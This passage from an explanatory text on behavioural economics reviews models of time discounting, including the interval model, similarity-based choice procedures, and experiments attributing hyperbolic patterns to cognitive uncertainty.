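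Over longer periods, the usual pattern returned. Value fell by about 4% a week over a 17-week wait, but by 10% a week over the first three weeks of that wait and 6% a week over the last three.

These students also discounted early intervals more than later ones of the same length, even though no payment was due in less than a week. Read's formula does not allow for such declining impatience when no reward is immediate. Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether the starting date matters. Scholten and Read wrote in 2006 that interval length had mattered in every relevant study, but the starting date only in some, where its effect was really a preference for immediate rewards. They added in 2010 that studies describing a wait as a delay, such as "in 1 year", mostly find an effect of the starting date, while those giving calendar dates mostly do not.

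To accommodate all these patterns, Scholten and Read proposed a model in which the discount fraction depends on both the start of an interval, a, and its end, b:

D(a, b) = [1 + α(b^τ − a^τ)^ϑ]^(−β/α)

The parameter β sets the overall amount of discounting. If τ is below 1, an interval of a given length produces less discounting the later it starts. If ϑ is above 1, very short intervals produce little discounting, so dividing a wait into them can reduce the total. Over longer intervals, the hyperbolic shape, which α controls, has the opposite effect, so dividing the wait increases the total.

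Scholten and Read took α to be the source of subadditivity and ϑ the source of superadditivity. In *Foundations and Properties of Time Discount Functions*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2014) prove that this is not quite right. If ϑ is 1 or less, the model is subadditive for every interval, whatever the value of α. If ϑ is above 1, neither property holds for every interval. The model fits the London students' average answers almost perfectly, but this is a weak test because the model has four parameters and there are only nine averages to fit.

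### Does the future look shorter than it is?

The interval model describes how the length of a wait affects people but doesn't explain why. One possible cause is that people misjudge time. Equal increases in the intensity of heat, sound or light feel smaller as the intensity grows. If people perceive future time in the same way, two years will feel less than twice as long as one.

Bradford, Dolan and Galizzi (2019), in *Looking ahead*, show how such a person could appear to discount hyperbolically. Suppose a delay of t feels as long as (1/α)·ln(1 + αt), and the person discounts this perceived time exponentially at a rate β. The share of value left is then

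exp[−(β/α)·ln(1 + αt)] = (1 + αt)^(−β/α)

When β equals α, this is the standard hyperbolic function. If perceived time is instead a power of t, the result has the same form as Read's formula.

In a laboratory experiment, 178 people made choices about real money with delays of one day to one year, and also judged how long periods of time felt. They perceived long periods as shorter, relative to short ones, than they really were. When Bradford and colleagues recalculated discount rates using perceived time, the rates were roughly constant from one week onwards, but people still discounted more between today and any later date. Misjudging time therefore accounted for much of the hyperbolic pattern, but not for this extra weight on the present, which resembles the one in the quasi-hyperbolic model.

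But compression alone does not make discounting subadditive. If a year feels eight units long and its first half feels five, the second half must feel three, and the parts still add up to the whole. Dividing the year matters only if people judge each interval afresh, so that the second half also feels five units long when they consider it by itself. The German respondents wanted almost the same compensation for either half, which suggests that many people judge intervals this way.

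An explanation based on time alone also does not easily explain Scholten and Read's later finding that the effect of dividing a wait depends on the amount of money at stake. They asked 205 people to choose between sums due in one, two, three and four weeks. One set of sums ranged from $26.40 to $30.60 and the other from $510 to $590.40, with almost identical percentage gains. With the large sums, 44 people made superadditive choices and 17 made subadditive ones. With the small sums, the numbers were 25 and 29. The difference is modest, but a week should feel equally long whether the reward for waiting is about $1 or $25. Scholten and Read concluded that people directly compare the sums as well as the dates, and they abandoned their interval model because it included only the comparison of dates.

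## Similarity between options and the difficulty of comparing them

If people compare sums with sums and dates with dates, they may not need to discount at all. Rubinstein (2003), in *Economics and Psychology*, suggested that many people choose between two dated payments in three steps:

1. They look for dominance. If one payment is both larger and sooner, they take it.
2. They look for similarity. If the dates look alike but the sums do not, they take the larger sum. If the sums look alike but the dates do not, they take the earlier payment.
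3. If they still have no answer, they use some other criterion, which Rubinstein does not specify.

He had worked out the idea for lotteries in *Similarity and decision-making under risk* (1988). Many people see little difference between a 25% chance and a 20% chance. Given a choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, they look only at the money and choose the $4,000. A certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000 differ noticeably in both probability and amount, so people need another criterion, and those who dislike risk take the $3,000. Similarity can therefore produce the certainty effect without anyone giving certainty extra weight.

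The procedure produces the usual reversal in the same way. Suppose someone sees today and a year from now as different, but ten years and eleven years as similar. Between $100 in ten years and $120 in eleven, she ignores the dates and takes the $120. Between $100 today and $120 in a year, neither the dates nor the sums look similar, and her other criterion may well favour the $100. An experimenter who asked her to name matching sums would also find a falling discount rate. She would prefer any clearly larger sum in eleven years to $100 in ten, so the sum she finds equally good must be close to $100. The sum in a year that matches $100 today must be clearly larger, because otherwise she would take the money today.

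After ten years, the same two dates will no longer seem similar, and she may switch to the $100. So the procedure also allows longitudinal reversals. Read and colleagues did not find more switches towards the smaller, sooner sum. This is evidence against the procedure, but it is stronger evidence against hyperbolic discounting, because the procedure's open third step makes its prediction vaguer.

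*Similarity Judgments and Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice* (Leland, 2002) had presented a very similar model a year earlier. In it, the reversal occurs only if people judge dates by their ratio. Suppose two delays look alike when the longer is less than one and a half times the shorter. One month and two months then look different, but eleven and twelve months look alike. If people compared the delays by their difference instead, the two pairs would look equally similar, and postponing both payments would not change the choice. A ratio rule also treats the present differently from any later date, because no delay, however short, is a small multiple of zero.

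Leland assumes that people choose at random when similarity doesn't favor either option. Someone who sees a clear difference both between $20 and $25 and between one month and two will choose at random between $20 in one month and $25 in two. If both payments are delayed by another ten months, she will always pick the $25, because eleven and twelve months seem similar to her.

### Choices that hyperbolic discounting rules out

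Rubinstein then used hypothetical payments to look for choices that fit his procedure but not hyperbolic discounting. In autumn 2002 he asked 222 students in Tel Aviv and Princeton to choose between $467.00 on 17 June 2004 and $607.07 on 17 June 2005, and 122 of them (55%) chose to wait the year. He asked another 234 students to choose between $467.00 on 16 June 2005 and $467.39 on 17 June 2005, and 126 of them (54%) chose not to wait the extra day.

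Nobody can make both choices if her discount rate is constant or declining and each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the one before. Let v(x) be the value she places on a sum x, and let δ be the share of value that remains after the wait from 16 to 17 June 2005. If she refuses to wait that day for 39 cents, then

v(467.00) > δ × v(467.39)

A one-day wait from any earlier date leaves a share of value no larger than δ, so she would refuse to wait then too. She would also refuse if the sum were larger, because it would lose more value over the day and the wait would still add only 39 cents. She therefore prefers $606.68 on 16 June 2005 to $607.07 on 17 June, and $606.29 on 15 June to $606.68 on 16 June. After 359 such steps she reaches $467.06 on 23 June 2004. Someone who gives up 39 cents to get her money one day sooner will certainly give up six cents to get it six days sooner, so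 she prefers $467.00 on 17 June 2004 to $607.07 a year later.

If the students discounted in this way, at least as many should have refused the year as refused the day. But 45% refused the year and 54% refused the day. Each student answered only one of the questions, however, so the experiment does not show any individual making both choices. The gap is also modest. Rubinstein calculated that random answers would fit his prediction this well about 3% of the time.

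Scholten and Read's survey provides better evidence about individuals. Respondents faced choices with the same structure, between $100 and a later $118 or $136. 55 people refused to wait three months for an extra $18 but agreed to wait six months for an extra $36, while only 12 did the reverse.

Rubinstein put his other questions to a politics class at Princeton, in two rounds two weeks apart. In the first round, students imagined that a new stereo was due in 60 days at a price of $960, and they could accept a one-day delay for $2 off. Of 164 students, 71 (43%) refused. In the second round, the stereo was due the next day at $1,080, and they could accept a 60-day delay for $120 off. Of 145 students, 45 (31%) refused. The discount was $2 a day both times, so a hyperbolic discounter who refused the one-day delay would also have to refuse the 60-day delay. Of the 81 students who answered both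 questions, 20 refused the one-day delay but accepted the 60-day delay, while 10 did the opposite. This is weak evidence against hyperbolic discounting, since random switching would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten.

The stereo and the 39 cents have another weakness as evidence for similarity. Both compare one day with a much longer wait, and people who discount short intervals at a higher rate than long ones would give the same answers. Only the remaining experiment keeps the interval constant. Students in the first round chose between two schedules of payments:

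- $1,000 on each of 1 April, 1 July, 1 October and 1 December
- $997 on each of 1 March, 1 June, 1 September and 1 November

Of 164 students, 56 (34%) chose the earlier, smaller payments. In the second round they faced only the last pair, $1,000 on 1 December or $997 on 1 November, and 78 of 145 (54%) chose the $997. A hyperbolic discounter who gives up $3 to bring forward the most distant payment by a month should do the same for the three nearer ones. But of the 81 students who answered both questions, 19 took the $997 when it was a single payment and refused it in the schedule, while six did the reverse.

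Rubinstein argues that people see each schedule as a whole. The two lists of dates look alike, but the two lists of sums look less alike than $1,000 and $997 do, so people choose based on the sums. With only one payment, the sums and the dates both look alike, so people fall back on the third step.

This is plausible, but it shows how loosely similarity can be defined. Dates a month apart have to look alike in the schedules, while 60 and 61 days have to look different in the stereo question, as do two consecutive days in June 2005, more than two years away. Scholten and Read offer a partial defence, having found that people treat a wait as longer when they stand to gain little by it. That would help explain the 39 cents, but hardly the schedules, where students ignored a month even though only a few dollars were at stake. Unless the experimenter finds out beforehand what each person sees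 as similar, the procedure can fit almost any answer.

### Testing simple rules against discount functions

In the first experiment of *Intertemporal similarity* (Stevens, 2016), German participants chose between real sums of up to €20 with delays of up to 85 days, then judged whether pairs of sums and pairs of delays were "similar" or "different". Stevens fitted each discount function to one set of a person's choices and used it to predict another set. The discount functions predicted 70% to 74% of the choices correctly. Models that applied similarity first, and used a discount function only when similarity did not determine the choice, predicted 77% to 79%.

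Similarity predicted 86% of choices on the questions it could decide, compared with 65% for the standard hyperbolic function. Leland's version did worse overall, at 69%, because many people did not choose at random when similarity could not decide. They seem to have used a consistent third step, which discounting describes reasonably well.

The improvement was 23 percentage points in an experiment with imaginary money whose questions Stevens had designed to distinguish between the two accounts, but only three points in another that used more ordinary questions. There was no improvement for losses. The comparison also somewhat favours similarity, because the similarity models used each person's own judgments and the discount functions did not. People gave those judgments after choosing, so some may have called two sums similar because they had just treated them that way.

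Other rules weigh differences instead of ignoring them. Ericson, White and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Money Earlier or Later* that people consider four quantities: the difference between the sums, the difference between the dates, and each of these differences as a proportion of the average. A weighted total of the four determines the probability of choosing the later payment. In one of their examples, a person has a 68% chance of choosing $20 tomorrow over $10 today. If both payments are delayed by ten days, the chance rises to 72%, because one day is now a much smaller proportion of the average delay while the other three quantities are unchanged.

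They gave 1,000 people 25 imaginary choices each, worded in one of five ways. They then repeatedly fitted the models to three-quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. Their rule and two related ones, including a later model by Scholten and Read, beat exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting under every wording. David Laibson, one of the authors, had popularised the quasi-hyperbolic function. They did not test Rubinstein's procedure, so their results support only the broader idea that people compare options one dimension at a time. Eye-tracking studies also support this idea, according to *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*.

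### Discounting without any delay

A rule that predicts choices may still reflect people's preferences. Someone who treats ten years and eleven years as alike may not mind the extra year. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) separated preferences from errors in *Complexity and Time* by setting problems that require the arithmetic of discounting but involve no delay.

In the ordinary version of their task, participants chose between, say, $50 in 12 months and various smaller sums today. This list of choices, like Halevy's, showed how much the delayed $50 was worth to each person. In the other version, which the authors call an atemporal mirror, the $50 was "shrunk 12 times", by 4% each time, and the participant received what was left immediately. That payment is worth 50 × 0.96^12 = $30.64 to anybody, however patient, and a person who values it differently can only lose money.

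Five hundred people did both the mirrors and the delay task, in random order. The mirrors used real money, while the delay task used hypothetical payments with waits of up to seven years. In the mirrors, people systematically undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued payments that had shrunk many times. As a result, they seemed to discount at a falling rate, and the fall was 86% as steep as in the delay task. People's answers to the mirrors also correlated with their own answers to the matching delay problems, with a correlation coefficient of 0.34.

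Enke and colleagues attribute both patterns to insensitivity, meaning that answers change too little as the delay grows. Suppose a person discounts exponentially, at 4% a month, but finds the calculation hard. She has a rough idea of the right answer and moves it a fifth of the way towards $25, the middle of the range.

| Delay of the $50 | Correct value | Her answer | Yearly loss of value her answer implies |
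|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $48.00 | $43.40 | 82% |
| 12 months | $30.64 | $29.51 | 41% |
| 84 months | $1.62 | $6.30 | 26% |

She actually discounts future rewards by 39% a year at every delay, but the same pull towards the middle makes her look extremely impatient over a month and unusually patient over seven years.

If this is what happens, people who are least sure of their answers should look the most hyperbolic. After each list, Enke and colleagues asked another 645 people how certain they were that they valued the payment at about the sum they had indicated. They call the remaining doubt cognitive uncertainty. They also repeated two lists for each person to see whether the answers changed. People expressed some doubt about 75% of their decisions and gave a different answer to 60% of the repeated lists.

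Between waits of about one month and seven years, people's implied yearly discounting fell by a factor of 4.5 when they had doubts and by a factor of two when they had none. Among decisions that showed neither doubt nor inconsistency, the decline was a tenth as strong as among the others. The same people were also less sensitive to delay on the lists they felt less sure about. The pattern also held for 500 people who had a chance of receiving real meal vouchers, with waits of up to a year.

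Doubt might reflect mixed feelings about waiting rather than trouble with the calculation. Enke and colleagues tested whether difficulty itself matters by making the task harder. They wrote the amounts as arithmetic for some people, so that $40 became "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12", and the dates as arithmetic for others. Everyone had a 25-second time limit. Average cognitive uncertainty rose from 22% to 35%, and choices became more hyperbolic. The time limit may have contributed, since the experiment did not vary it separately.

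Together, these results are strong evidence that errors produce much of the hyperbolic pattern in such tasks. Enke and colleagues put the share at about 90%, which is harder to accept because people have to attempt a calculation in a mirror but may not attempt one when thinking about money in seven years. Choice lists may also encourage people to switch somewhere near the middle. Enke and colleagues note that experiments in which people divide a budget between two dates often find a β of about 1, which they take as a sign that shortcuts depend on the details of the task.

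Dividing an interval had as strong an effect in the mirrors as in the delay task, where only uncertain people showed the effect. The mirrors involved no future time, so a theory about how people perceive future time cannot explain the effect there.

### Which measures of present bias survive

Researchers often estimate β by fitting the quasi-hyperbolic function to a person's answers across short and long delays. When Enke and colleagues did this with the mirrors, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 but got a β of 0.85. Researchers would normally take a β that low as clear evidence of present bias, but every payment in the mirrors was immediate. In the delay task, β was 0.87 for decisions made without cognitive uncertainty and 0.72 for decisions made with it. Insensitivity to delay makes people undervalue slightly delayed payments, and the function can fit this only with a lower β.

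A study can instead change only the starting date, as Keren and Roelofsma did, so insensitivity to the length of the wait should not matter. Enke and colleagues compared waits of four or six months that began immediately with equal waits that began later. In the delay task, people's implied yearly discounting was about four percentage points lower for the later wait. In the mirrors it was about four points higher, so the errors went in the opposite direction to the effect. The effect was no larger among uncertain people or in the harder versions of the task.

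Difficulty therefore explains why people seem to discount at a much lower rate when an experimenter lengthens the wait, but not the original reversal between 100 and 110 guilders. When the interval is constant, a real preference for the present remains, but it is much smaller than the fitted values of β suggest.

### Errors and shortcuts

A hyperbolic discounter may benefit from committing herself in advance, because her later wishes will conflict with her present ones. The person in the table has no such conflict. Her answers do not match her own preferences, so a calculator would help her more than a commitment. Enke and colleagues conclude that policy should try to reduce such errors rather than accommodate them as tastes.

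*Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, an earlier working paper by Enke and Graeber, found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. But that advice is only right for short waits. Over seven years, the same error makes people too patient, so good advice would be to be less patient.

A shortcut based on similarity need not be a mistake if thinking takes effort. Adriani and Sonderegger (2020), in *Optimal similarity judgments in intertemporal choice (and beyond)*, assume that people distinguish between two dates or two sums only when the difference is worth the attention, and show that this alone can produce preference reversals. Their model also explains why some things look alike and others do not, which Rubinstein and Leland leave out.

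On this view, ignoring 39 cents is sensible because a person can lose at most 39 cents by doing so. But if the same choice keeps recurring, someone who would rather have $607.07 than $467 a year earlier could still give up the whole difference by ignoring 39 cents each time.
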